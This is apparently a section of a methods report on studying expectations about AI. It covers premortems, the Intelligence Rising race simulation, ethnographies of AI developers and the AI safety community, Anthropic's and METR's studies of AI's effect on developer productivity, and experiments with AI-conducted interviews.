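A premortem asks a group to explain an imagined failure. For the company in the example, the facilitator might say, "It is October 2028, and we have stopped using research agents after a disaster. What happened?" Participants spend a few minutes alone writing down reasons, then read them out to the group. The Uncertainty Project's *Pre-Mortem* includes the rule that nobody may object during the reading. Finally, the group chooses the most serious reasons and changes the plan.

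Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, contrasts the premortem with an ordinary critique, in which people say what might go wrong. Many people keep their doubts about a plan to themselves because they don't want to seem disloyal or difficult. In a premortem, everyone is asked to find fault, so a person who finds none stands out.

McDermott (2023) recalls that about 20 years earlier, when she was a new graduate, Klein got everyone talking at a project meeting by asking for reasons why the project had failed. By contrast, when she joined a class he taught in 2022, a request for comments on a plan met with silence. But at the earlier meeting she had also felt pressure to say something insightful to show that she belonged. Such pressure can lead people to give clever reasons instead of likely ones.

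The evidence that premortems work is limited. Klein writes that a 1989 study found that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. Collins, in *The premortem*, points out that this is the only research Klein cites and calls the academic literature thin. Collins also describes a 2010 experiment by Veinott and colleagues with 178 students. A premortem reduced the students' confidence in a plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons did, which is an improvement only if they had been too confident.

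A 2017 master's thesis, *Improving Planning*, also measured performance. Working in teams, 52 army cadets completed six timed field exercises, half of them with a premortem and half with the usual military method of evaluating a plan. With the premortem, the teams committed fewer fouls and took no longer. In a second experiment, 72 people evaluated a plan for an engineering task, using either a premortem or a worst-case scenario. The number of reasons and solutions they came up with didn't differ significantly between the two methods. Thinking about failure may therefore matter more than pretending that it has already happened, although an experiment of this size could easily miss a modest difference.

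A premortem can't show how likely a failure is, because the facilitator has told everyone to assume it happened. Listing thirty reasons why research agents caused a disaster, rather than three, doesn't make the disaster more likely. The list is useful as a set of possible failure points. Klein also thinks the exercise prepares a team to notice early signs of trouble, and writing a warning sign next to each reason can help, as in the example of the 20 reports.

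### Intelligence Rising

In a role-play, unlike a chain of consequences drawn on paper, other people react to each move, often in ways the player didn't foresee. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising that three of the researchers ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players.

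The players form four teams. Two play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and two play technology companies. On each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions of any kind and which AI research to fund, without knowing what the others have chosen. A team can also keep its choices secret. The facilitator then decides what happens based on each team's budget and its military, cyber and diplomatic strength, sometimes rolling dice. Research advances along a fixed tree of technologies towards AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys such a system rolls dice to find out whether it is safe.

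Twelve patterns recurred across the games. For example, teams spied on each other, and companies stressed safety to governments while neglecting it themselves. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the same final turn. In about a third of the more recent games, competition for computing power was the main reason for China's actions towards Taiwan, and China took over the island's chip factories. Good endings almost always required rivals to cooperate.

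Some of these patterns come from the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that companies usually outpaced governments, but they had designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. Players rarely overcame the governments' disadvantage, but this can't show that real governments share it.

The rules do less to explain another result, which is that no team ever delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns. The facilitators explicitly offered this choice in almost every game, and many players knew a lot about AI risk. If the 43 games were independent tests, the true rate of such delays would probably be below about 7 per cent. Players sometimes agreed to pause before anyone had reached the most advanced systems, and those games often went better. Stopping may become harder as the prize gets closer, a possibility worth investigating. But players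 who deploy an unsafe system lose only a game, without the lawsuits, resignations and catastrophe that a real executive could face, so the result is mainly evidence of how people behave when they play to win a race.

The players were also mostly from Europe and North America, and many were more comfortable playing Western roles than Chinese ones. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observe that the players portrayed China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States. This is evidence of how these players imagine China, but only very weak evidence of what its government would do.

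### Four influences on a group's answers

Facilitators influence a game whenever they decide what happens next. The three who ran Intelligence Rising also designed it and wrote up the results, and they acknowledge "pushing narratives in particular directions". They filled in report forms for only 17 of the 43 games and relied on memory or reports to clients for the others. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), which describes an early version, lists several purposes for the game, including exploring plausible futures, raising awareness and promoting shared visions. These purposes can conflict. For example, the designers made AI progress in the game faster than they expected it to be, so that players would come to think it might be fast. A player who says afterwards that progress might be fast has learned what the designers wanted to teach. Researchers could measure this effect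 by randomly assigning groups to a fast or slow version and asking players what they expect before and after. Facilitators who had no part in the design could also run some of the games.

Dominant speakers leave less time for everyone else. If one member of a group of eight talks for half of an hour-long session, the other seven have just over four minutes each. Experts can also dominate a discussion, because people who don't follow a technical point can't dispute it. Smith and colleagues sent out reading material beforehand, and their groups sometimes kept the discussion less technical so that everyone could take part, which frustrated some participants. They also kept each group together for all three sessions, which helped the groups build on earlier work but would also have let a forceful member influence every session. The Hungarian panel changed groups on the first day, which limits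 any one person's influence but spreads their ideas to more people. Whatever the grouping, participants can write down their own answers before anyone speaks, as in a premortem, and vote privately at the end.

Familiar stories attract groups as well as individuals like the Budapest students who imagined robot uprisings. Players of Intelligence Rising often resisted the idea that a single company could become rich enough to control the future. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect that this was partly a failure of imagination, since the East India Company once held enormous power. But the players may have been right about modern markets. To help tell which, a facilitator can ask the players what would stop such a company, and check whether they name a law or a competitor or only repeat that it couldn't happen. The facilitator can also give groups different starting points. If one group starts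 from a rich company and another from a weak government, and both reach the same story, the facilitator at least knows that the starting point didn't produce it.

Vivid detail can make a future seem likely. Adding events to a story can't make it more probable, but the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in the 1980s that people often judge the longer story to be more probable. This may affect even experienced facilitators. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that running the games made them much more worried about an AI race, and particularly about a war over AI. The games may have shown them a real danger they had overlooked, but the wars broke out under rules they had written, so the number of simulated wars doesn't indicate how likely a real one is.

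To counter this, participants can privately estimate the probability of each step and multiply the results, as in the example of the research agents. They can also explain the opposite outcome. Gandhi's (2021) experiments included a "preparade", the counterpart of a premortem, in which people give reasons for a success. A group that can explain the research agents' success as easily as their failure learns that explaining an outcome well does not mean it will happen.

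### What the published studies leave out

Readers can allow for these influences only if researchers report how they ran the exercise. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviews 59 papers from January 2015 to January 2025 that used scenarios to explore emerging technologies, 21 of them mainly about AI. The review covers who wrote the scenarios, who judged them and how much power the participants had.

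In 21 of the 59 papers, participants were only consulted, for example by ranking options or giving feedback, and in 19 of these, experts alone wrote the scenarios. People who rate an expert's story show how they react to the future that expert imagined, but perhaps nothing about the futures they imagine themselves. Participants had real authority over the process in only five papers. In 19 of the 59, the researchers wrote scenarios from what they had observed among participants, so the wording and some of the connections between events may be the researchers' own. "Entangled AI" came about in much the same way.

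Barnett and colleagues didn't record whether the papers they reviewed said who facilitated the sessions, how many participants supported each idea, how likely participants thought it was, or whether anyone later compared the scenarios with events, so their review can't show how often papers omit these details. The articles about the three AI exercises described above omit some of them, and none reports how likely participants thought the futures were.

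A short appendix could fill most of these gaps by including the facilitator's script, the ideas each person wrote down before the discussion, the private votes at the end, and the ideas the researchers dropped when they combined the results. Readers could then see whether eight people who agreed at the end of a workshop had agreed from the start, or whether seven of them had changed their answers after hearing the first person speak.

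## Observing what developers and users do

Ethnographers spend weeks or years observing what people do unprompted at work, rather than taking them away from it to ask about the future, as workshop organisers do. This is slower than interviewing, but it can reveal expectations that people act on without stating them. For example, a manager who thinks AI agents will soon write most of the code may stop hiring junior programmers. A team may leave a gap in its road map for the spring, to make room for a model that doesn't exist yet. Jokes about who will be made redundant first may amuse people in one office and upset them in another.

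Observing which work people check is especially informative, because it allows a rough estimate of how often they expect serious mistakes. Suppose that checking a change written by an AI agent takes a programmer 15 minutes, and that repairing a serious mistake missed at this stage takes ten hours. Checking saves time if more than 2.5 per cent of changes contain such a mistake (0.25 ÷ 10). A programmer who has stopped checking is therefore acting as if fewer than one change in 40 does, whatever they say about AI in an interview. But this holds only if the programmer bears the consequences of the mistake. If another team does the repairs, or the manager rewards only the number of finished changes, skipping the check is weak evidence of what the programmer expects. The ethnographer therefore has to stay long enough to learn who repairs mistakes and what the manager rewards.

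### Getting in, taking part and writing it down

Ethnographers first need permission from whoever runs the place and from the people they will watch. They also have to agree in advance what they may write down and who can see a draft. For *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), the first author spent 12 weeks as a member of a team developing a large language model with help from teaching specialists, and joined its meetings and informal discussions. One aim was to trace how the team defined "good" performance and how it divided responsibilities between the model and people, a division that is an expectation about AI even if the team never calls it one.

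The study gives a good reason to observe a team in person. Models behave unpredictably, and the standards for judging them change during a project, so the final document won't show why the team settled on one standard and dropped another. But a researcher who speaks in meetings influences the decisions under study and may come to share the team's outlook. Twelve weeks is long enough to watch standards change but usually too short to learn whether an expectation was right.

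Ethnographers write up field notes the same day and keep what they saw and heard separate from their interpretation. An invented note might read: "14:10. L. accepts the agent's change without opening it. Says it's only a test file." The ethnographer's guess that this team doesn't think of tests as real code goes in a separate column. That afternoon the ethnographer can ask L. what would have made her open the file, which will probably get a more useful answer than asking whether she trusts AI.

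Interviewers who can't stay to watch people work can still ask to see examples of what they did. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026) draws on interviews with people in Kenyan and Nigerian small businesses about the AI tools they used, how they verified the output, and where the tools failed on local work. Nine participants shared screenshots or other output, which helps tie an interview to something that actually happened. The fieldwork ran from July to October 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release, so the study describes people getting used to much weaker tools than those available when it was published.

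A researcher's questions can't have influenced documents that already existed, such as job advertisements, road maps and rules for reviewing code. But people wrote these documents for other purposes, and a team may promise more in a road map than anyone expects it to deliver, because it has to win a budget.

Finally, ethnographers show their interpretations to the people they studied. Textor's interviewees, who knew their own expectations best, could correct a summary of them. A team has less authority over an account of its habits, since the ethnographer may have noticed something the team overlooks. If the team objects, the ethnographer should publish the objection with a reply.

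### Forsythe among the builders of expert systems

Starting in the mid-1980s, the anthropologist Diana Forsythe spent several years taking part in the life of laboratories that built expert systems. These programs applied rules obtained from a human specialist, such as a doctor, to new cases. In *Studying Those Who Study Us*, a collection of essays published after her death in 1997, Forsythe asks what the designers of these systems assumed about users and knowledge.

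When the engineers described their work, they talked about building systems and solving problems. She also saw them sit in meetings, answer mail and look after the computers, little of which they counted as work. They were selective in a similar way when they collected rules. They usually interviewed a specialist and treated the answers as a fair account of what the specialist did.

The finished systems tended to "fall off the knowledge cliff", meaning they handled cases the rules covered but failed abruptly just outside them. The builders considered this a purely technical problem. If an interviewer had asked them about the future of expert systems, they would probably have predicted that better software and more rules would solve it. Forsythe thought the failures also came from the builders' unspoken assumptions, in which case adding more rules of the same kind wouldn't help much. She could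 identify this possible source of failure, which the builders' explanation left out, because she had both watched them work and heard them describe the work.

Roy, in the course essay *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, objects that Forsythe looked too narrowly at these engineers. Any formal language for representing knowledge commits its users to assumptions about what exists and how to reason, so the blind spot may have come from tools that the wider AI community shared. AcaWiki's *Studying Those Who Study Us* also lists, among the chapters, a response to Forsythe by the sociologist James Fleck and her reply to him.

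We can't tell from one observer's notes which explanation is right, but an experiment might have shown it. If Forsythe was right, a system built by engineers who had watched specialists at work should fail less abruptly than one built from interviews alone. If the formal language was the cause, both systems should fail in much the same way.

### The research culture of AI safety

Some communities have no single workplace to visit. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 ethnography of the AI safety community, in which Ahmed and colleagues observed forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found close networks, a shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation. They also looked at career advice and research papers, and argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a student who comes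 for career advice may find a job and also form a detailed expectation of catastrophe.

Members then go to work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, so interviews with them may not count as independent evidence. If a frontier developer, a professor and a government adviser all expect automated research to get out of control, they may have reached that view separately, or they may have read the same forum post ten years ago. The same doubt applies to the participants whom Field and colleagues found through a safety programme.

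*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* warns of a "monoculture", but a close-knit community can still be right. People who noticed a real danger early would also have read one another's work and come to use the same words. The ethnography explains how the expectation spreads, but whether it is correct depends on the arguments and on what AI systems do.

In interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), held between March 2023 and February 2024, the interviewer asked AI safety researchers to answer from their own model of the world and not defer to others. People can follow that instruction in good faith and still repeat what they absorbed years earlier. An observer can at least see whose posts they link to and whose objections they answer.

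The AI safety community's habits may also be evidence of how soon its members expect advanced AI. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built an intellectual ecosystem outside academia. Someone who expects AI to transform the world within three years has little reason to spend a year waiting for peer review. But the researchers may simply dislike academic publishing. Asking them what they would do differently if they were sure advanced AI was 20 years away would help distinguish these explanations.

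Forums are also limited because people write posts for an audience and may share their doubts only with friends. According to a talk notice from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, Ahmed and colleagues have a second project on the work practices of AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend. Studying daily work should show more of what people leave out of their posts.

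### Why so little comes from inside frontier companies

Independent ethnographies of frontier companies are scarce. An ethnographer at one would see unreleased models, security measures and plans useful to competitors. The company would almost certainly want to approve the text, and would probably turn away a researcher who refused. Agreeing might mean dropping the most interesting findings. Anthropologists call research on people more powerful than themselves "studying up", and one of Forsythe's essays discusses its ethics and politics.

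Observational studies can also be out of date by the time they appear. If fieldwork takes a year and publication another two, the finished study describes people working with models that nobody uses any more. People also now design, train and test AI in so many scattered places that interviews, observation and document analysis all fall short, according to a panel description on NomadIT for a 2026 conference on science and technology studies.

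AI researchers may also undervalue such work. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) asked experts in AI safety and AI ethics how research with people fits into their fields. It attributes the differences it found largely to incompatible ideas about knowledge and low familiarity with the methods.

Journalists have filled part of the gap. Qureshi introduces a 2026 podcast interview with the writer Jasmine Sun, who has documented why AI researchers keep building something that some of them think could kill everyone. Sun recalls a man who said he was less worried about what happens to humans than about "the monkeys", meaning humans, still being in charge. He would be unlikely to say this in a recorded interview arranged by his employer. Sun doesn't think most people in the AI companies share his view. His remark shows that somebody in those circles holds this opinion or jokes about it, but readers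 will tend to remember such a striking remark as more typical than it was.

### Watching users

Users are easier to approach than frontier developers, but their use of AI is hard to observe, partly because an observer at the next desk might see only someone typing. *Configuration Work* (2025) points out that a language model gives every user different output and that the services are closed to outsiders. Many workers also started using AI on their own initiative and may worry about what others will think.

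The researchers responded by setting up a studio, where participants work under a protocol that deliberately strains their usual practices to make AI's part in the work easier to see. This loses some realism, because a person who would normally paste a paragraph into a chatbot without thinking may become careful when a researcher is present. The studio is therefore better for learning how people use AI than how often they use it.

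Users can also study their own experience, a method called autoethnography. *The interpreter as developer* (2026) is an autoethnography by an interpreter who built an interpreting tool, using a language model as architect and coding agent. The material includes the author's conversations with the AI during development, practice records, and recordings and usage data from paid assignments. An outsider could not easily have collected all this. The author directed the work and let the AI write the software, a division of labour that reflects where the author currently expects AI to be reliable. This is only one person's experience, though, and an interpreter who chooses to build a tool with an AI agent and write a paper about it is probably not typical.

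### Anthropic's study of its own staff

Anthropic can study its own staff without negotiating access. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. It also analysed 200,000 internal transcripts of work with Claude Code, a tool Claude uses to write and change software. The transcripts were from February and August 2025.

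On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59 per cent of their work, up from 28 per cent a year earlier, and that it made them 50 per cent more productive, up from 20 per cent. These figures imply that the productivity gain from Claude more than doubled, but that productivity itself rose by only a quarter (1.5 ÷ 1.2). More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. Respondents tended to hand over tasks that were boring, unimportant or easy to check, and to keep those that needed judgement about design.

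The transcripts show this boundary moving. Design and planning made up 1 per cent of Claude Code use in February and 9.9 per cent in August. Over the same period, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input in each transcript rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2. People seem to have trusted Claude with more, although Anthropic notes that teams may just have changed which work they used the tool for. The percentages are shares of use, so they don't measure how much planning Claude did in total.

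When asked about their careers, many engineers said it was hard to know what their jobs would look like in a few years. One felt they were coming to work every day "to put myself out of a job". Several said that people need coding skills to supervise Claude but get less practice when they use it, so their supervision may get worse as they rely on it more. Engineers were already acting on different expectations about this. One sometimes solved problems by hand that Claude could have solved, to stay in practice. Another admitted that their skills were fading but said they didn't need them any more.

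Only Anthropic could have obtained this material, but it also sells Claude and employs everyone who answered. The first item on its questionnaire, the *Claude at Work Survey*, is the respondent's name. Anthropic acknowledges that people may therefore have exaggerated the benefits, and may have misremembered how they worked a year earlier. Of the 132 respondents, 68 answered a general invitation on internal channels and 64 answered one of 207 direct messages. The interviewees were the first 53 to respond, and they may well have had stronger opinions about Claude than their colleagues.

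Praise for Claude from a named employee is therefore weak evidence that Claude is good. Complaints, such as the reports that cleaning up Claude's code made some tasks take longer, deserve more weight. The fear of becoming irrelevant is harder to classify, because it sounds like a complaint but also suggests that the product is powerful.

Anthropic supports the 50 per cent figure with a record that doesn't depend on memory. When its engineers adopted Claude Code, merged pull requests (proposed changes that become part of the software) per engineer per day rose by 67 per cent. But that number can also rise when people split the same work into smaller changes, and respondents estimated that 27 per cent of their Claude-assisted work would not otherwise have been done. Some of that extra work was presumably worth less than the work they would have done anyway. To measure how much time AI saves,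 researchers have to fix the tasks first and then decide at random who gets to use AI.

### The METR trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which METR paid 16 experienced open-source developers $150 an hour to work on their own projects, to which they had contributed for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on that task. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, between February and June 2025. When allowed AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

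Becker and colleagues also asked 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning to predict the result and offered them money for accuracy. The table shows their average predictions, converted to minutes for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economics experts | 61 |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Forecast by the developers | 76 |
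| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The 95 per cent interval for the measured time runs from 102 to 139 minutes. The developers had expected AI to save 24 per cent of their time, and after using it they still believed it had saved 20 per cent, but it had increased the time they took by 19 per cent. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they had a good idea of which tasks would be long, but not of how AI would change the time they took.

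The developers acted on their mistaken expectation that AI would save time. They were free not to use AI when they thought it wouldn't help, but they used it in about 84 per cent of the cases that the researchers could check on labelled screen recordings. An ethnographer in the room would have been right to conclude that they expected AI to save time. A longer stay or better field notes would not have prevented the ethnographer from wrongly concluding that it did, because nobody does the same task both with and without AI.

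The recordings and interviews suggest some reasons for the slowdown. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they had to write prompts, wait for output and review it. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five, including the developers' overoptimism, their deep knowledge of the projects, and the size and complexity of the code. Some developers said working with AI took less effort, which they may have mistaken for less time, but the evidence for this is unclear.

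All this limits how far the result applies. Domenic Denicola, one of the participants, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser's engine in JavaScript. AI could easily be more useful on a small new project, or to someone who doesn't know the code. Another participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, questions how clean the study was but finds the slowdown plausible for those tasks and models. When asked, he agrees that the result should make him less confident that AI now speeds him up, and that it does.

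### When developers won't work without AI

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. This time the returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and the new developers took 4 per cent less (15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include zero, but METR is more worried that the developers had become reluctant to give up AI.

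Some developers refused to take part in METR's study because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusing easier. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one never finished any of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. Other participants ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task had taken.

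In an invented example, a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest, saving 25 per cent overall. If the developer withholds three of the five tasks that suit AI, the experiment includes two tasks with a 50 per cent saving and five with none, and measures a saving of only 14 per cent. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates, but considers the data very weak evidence of how much larger.

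The refusals are also a kind of field observation, and turning down paid work to avoid working without AI is stronger evidence of what a person expects than a questionnaire rating. It doesn't show that AI saves that person time, because people in the first trial kept choosing tools that slowed them down, and they may care more about making the work easier than finishing it sooner.

METR has since tried cheaper methods, including a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 (METR, 2026). Respondents reported that AI made them a median of three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. The difference makes sense if AI leads people to do more low-value tasks. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours on an experiment and two hours using AI to make a data display that would have taken 20 hours by hand. This work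 would have taken 40 hours without AI instead of 22, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But if the display is worth only as much as three more hours on the experiment, the researcher has produced 23 hours' worth of value in 22 hours, a gain of about 5 per cent.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the earlier trial, or they may have overcorrected. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. It also examined seven people who had claimed at least tenfold gains in value on two or more questions. It could inspect published work by two of them, and concluded that both were overstating the gain.

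Researchers can also study records of what people did with an agent. METR (2026) used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time the staff had spent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. The researcher regards these as a soft upper bound and thinks the true productivity gain is substantially lower. The method covers only work that people chose to give to Claude Code, some of which they would never have done by hand.

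Epoch AI, a research organisation, used a version of this method to study a frontier company from the outside. OpenAI develops its coding agent Codex partly in public, so Epoch could estimate the engineers' effort from their pull requests. It had to infer from timestamps which days each person had worked on a change and divide the hours evenly among them, and it had no record of the actual hours to check its estimates against.

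## Using AI to conduct and code interviews

METR had a language model read thousands of records of people's work. A model can also conduct interviews. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in two months, whereas Anthropic used Claude to interview 80,508 people in one week of December 2025. Nobody could read that many interviews closely, so Claude coded them as well. A researcher who interviews 25 people can see whether the follow-up questions were good and whether the labels match what people said, but in a study as large as Anthropic's, somebody has to test both.

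### How Anthropic Interviewer works

Anthropic Interviewer is a version of Claude with instructions for holding interviews. *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three stages. In the planning stage, researchers give Claude their goals, their hypotheses about the people they want to interview, and advice on good interviewing. Claude then drafts the questions and the researchers edit them. In the interviewing stage, Claude asks each participant the questions in a typed conversation of 10 to 15 minutes and adds follow-up questions based on the replies. In the analysis stage, a researcher and Claude search the transcripts for quotations and answers to the research questions, while a separate AI tool groups the themes and counts how many participants raised each.

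Anthropic first tried the tool on 1,250 professionals: 1,000 from the general workforce, 125 from creative occupations and 125 from science. It recruited them through crowdworking platforms, which offer small paid jobs online, but all of them had another main occupation. In the general group, 55 per cent were anxious about how AI would affect their future, and 48 per cent had considered moving into work that mainly involves overseeing AI systems. One interpreter was already preparing to change trades in the belief that AI would replace most interpreters, which is good evidence that the belief was sincere but weak evidence that it is correct.

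Nearly 98 per cent of participants rated their satisfaction with the conversation at 5 or more out of 7. They evidently didn't mind the interviewer, but their ratings don't show how good its questions were, because they couldn't know what a better interviewer would have asked.

### Wishes and worries from 80,508 Claude users

The larger study, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (March 2026), covers people in 159 countries, speaking 70 languages. According to *What do you want from AI?*, a commentary on the study by Hybrid Horizons, Claude asked each person four questions. The first was what they had last used AI for, and the second, the main question, was "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" Claude then asked whether AI had ever taken a step towards that vision, and whether AI could develop in ways that went against it or against the person's values.

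Claude put each person's wish into a single category. The largest was "professional excellence" (18.8 per cent), in which AI handles routine tasks so that people can do more valuable work. Personal transformation (13.7 per cent), help with managing life (13.5 per cent) and more free time (11.1 per cent) came next.

A follow-up question changed many of the answers. People often began by saying they wanted to be more productive, and Claude then asked what that would make possible. Someone who wanted AI to automate e-mails turned out to want more time with family. An office worker in Colombia said that being more efficient had let them cook with their mother the previous Tuesday instead of finishing tasks.

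A questionnaire with one box would have recorded only "efficiency". But the follow-up also steers people. Almost anyone asked what a wish would make possible, and then what that would make possible, will eventually mention family, health or happiness, and the last answer isn't necessarily truer than the first. Since each person counted in only one category, the number of follow-ups could determine whether they were counted as wanting better work or more free time. Anthropic could show how much this matters by separately classifying the answers given before and after the follow-up.

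The most common worry was unreliability, including invented facts and the effort of checking for them (26.7 per cent). Jobs and the economy came second (22.3 per cent) and the loss of human autonomy third (21.9 per cent). Each person could be counted under several worries, and the average was 2.3 per person. Existential risk, which includes AI escaping human control, was raised by 6.7 per cent, while 11.7 per cent worried that AI would be too restricted.

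These answers are hopes and fears, because none of the four questions asks what people think will happen. Someone who mentioned jobs may think mass unemployment likely, or may only have been naming something that would spoil the wish. Anthropic did separate people who had seen a harm from those who anticipated one. Some 37 per cent discussed unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions, with 29 per cent having seen it and 8 per cent expecting it. For economic displacement, 4 per cent had seen it and 14 per cent expected it. The worry about unreliability is therefore mostly based on experience with the AI systems of 2025, while the worry about displacement is mostly about the future, which Claude users are no better placed than anyone else to predict.

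### Who answered, and who was asking

The participants had personal Claude accounts and chose to accept an invitation, so the sample missed people who had tried Claude, found it useless and left. Anthropic acknowledges that the participants were active users who already found AI valuable enough to keep using, and that asking about hopes first may have made the interviews more positive. Anthropic excluded people who didn't answer the question about concerns, but others may have put less effort into their answers because the question came late.

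Anthropic's YouGov survey of Americans, which also covered people who don't use AI, found far more worry.

| Worry | Claude users, open question | Americans, list of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 22.3% | 64% |
| Losing the ability to think for oneself | 16.3% | 56% |
| Misinformation | 13.6% | 52% |

Self-selection explains only part of this. Only 24.6 per cent of the North American interviewees raised jobs or the economy, while 54 per cent of people who use AI daily at work said in the survey that they worried about job loss. Most of that gap probably exists because the survey listed possible harms, whereas an open question captures only what comes to mind in a few minutes of typing. The interviews are better evidence of what people think of unprompted, and the survey is better evidence of what they agree with when prompted.

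The interviewer was also a product of the company running the study. Some participants may have softened their criticism of AI because an AI was asking. Others had a reason to exaggerate it, since Anthropic also uses the answers to improve its models and services, as it explains in a privacy notice. A user who wants Claude to refuse fewer requests could use the interview to lobby for that. To measure these effects, a university could run the same interview plan under its own name with another company's model, and randomly assign people to the two versions.

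A larger sample doesn't help with any of this. When one model conducts every interview, any slant in its questions runs through every transcript, so a researcher can't detect it by comparing transcripts, as they could if one of ten human interviewers asked leading questions. In the first study, Claude drafted its questions from a prompt containing the researchers' hypotheses, so the slant could have come from the researchers.

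Follow-up questions can also reveal who participants are. Anthropic published the transcripts of the first study with the participants' consent. Of the 125 scientists, 24 had mentioned a publication, and *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) reports that a language model helped to identify the work of six of them. In several cases, the scientist had given the identifying details only when the AI interviewer asked for more. This is a problem for interviews with frontier developers, because the details that let an outsider check a claim are often the ones that identify the speaker.

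### AI and human interviewers compared

In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned university students in Copenhagen to a human or an AI interviewer. All the interviews were typed chats about times when the student had needed help with their studies. The two human interviewers had some training but weren't experts. The AI interviewer was a small language model running on the researchers' own computers. It asked a fixed set of main questions and wrote only the follow-ups itself.

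Guven and colleagues analysed 41 interviews, some conducted by an AI and the rest by people. Both kinds took about the same time, but the AI asked more than twice as many questions and collected roughly 65 per cent more text. The human interviewers got longer answers to each question, although this difference could be due to chance. Students used the skip button 22 times, and only with the AI. Skipping a person's question may feel rude, so human interviewers perhaps get some answers that people would rather not give.

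Two coders also scored how specific the answers were, from 1 to 5. *AInterviewer* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, gives averages of 3.8 for the human interviewers and 3.5 for the AI. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with so few students the true difference could be as large as three quarters of a point. The experiment therefore can't show that the AI's interviews were as good.

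The AI also malfunctioned on the first day. It repeated questions, and in one interview it produced long off-topic passages. Guven and colleagues discarded that day's four AI interviews, kept the four human ones and repaired the system. Their conclusions hold without the first day's data, but researchers who adopt such a tool should expect similar malfunctions on some days.

Because both groups typed, the experiment leaves out much of what a human interviewer can do in person. The 343 interviews collected for *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026) contain about 49 exchanges each, compared with about 22 in the Copenhagen chats, and the interviewers often say "mmmm" or "yes" to keep someone talking. In a typed chat, an interviewer cannot hear hesitation or tell whether a participant who has gone silent is thinking or has stepped away.

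Speech brings some of this back, but only if the software can tell a pause from the end of an answer. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a voice system built on an OpenAI model interviewed 15 students about AI in their lives, studies and future jobs. The system often couldn't tell pauses from finished answers, and several students felt interrupted. When asked how AI will change their career, people may well need a few seconds before saying anything they haven't said before.

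The system also seldom followed up on students' answers. Only 21 of its 428 turns (4.9 per cent) asked for an example or more detail. The researchers had told it to ask one question at a time, but 28.7 per cent of the turns with a question had more than one, and students frequently answered only the first. They felt less social pressure than with a person but also went into less depth. An interviewer like this could collect worries about AI, but finding the mechanism behind a worry requires asking "And what would have to happen before that?" several times in a row.

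Neither study tested Anthropic's tool, and both used models that are weak by the standards of late 2026. Zhang and colleagues call their percentages a snapshot of one model. There is little other evidence. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) reports on two studies that didn't compare AI interviews with human ones, and it doesn't claim that the two are equivalent. Guven and colleagues describe their comparison as the first, but *MimiTalk* (2025), a paper on an AI interviewing system, had already compared AI and human interviews that followed the same outline. For research on the future of AI, the most useful experiment would give some developers an hour with an expert human interviewer and others an hour with an AI interviewer, then count the mechanisms and checkable claims that each interviewer obtained.

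### What people say they do with AI

The maker of an AI interviewer can compare people's accounts of how they use AI with its own usage records. In the first study, 65 per cent of participants said AI's main role in their work was augmentative, meaning that it works with them on a task. The other 35 per cent said it was automative, meaning that it does the task for them. In Anthropic's records of conversations with Claude, 47 per cent of tasks involved augmentation and 49 per cent automation. The rest were unclassified.

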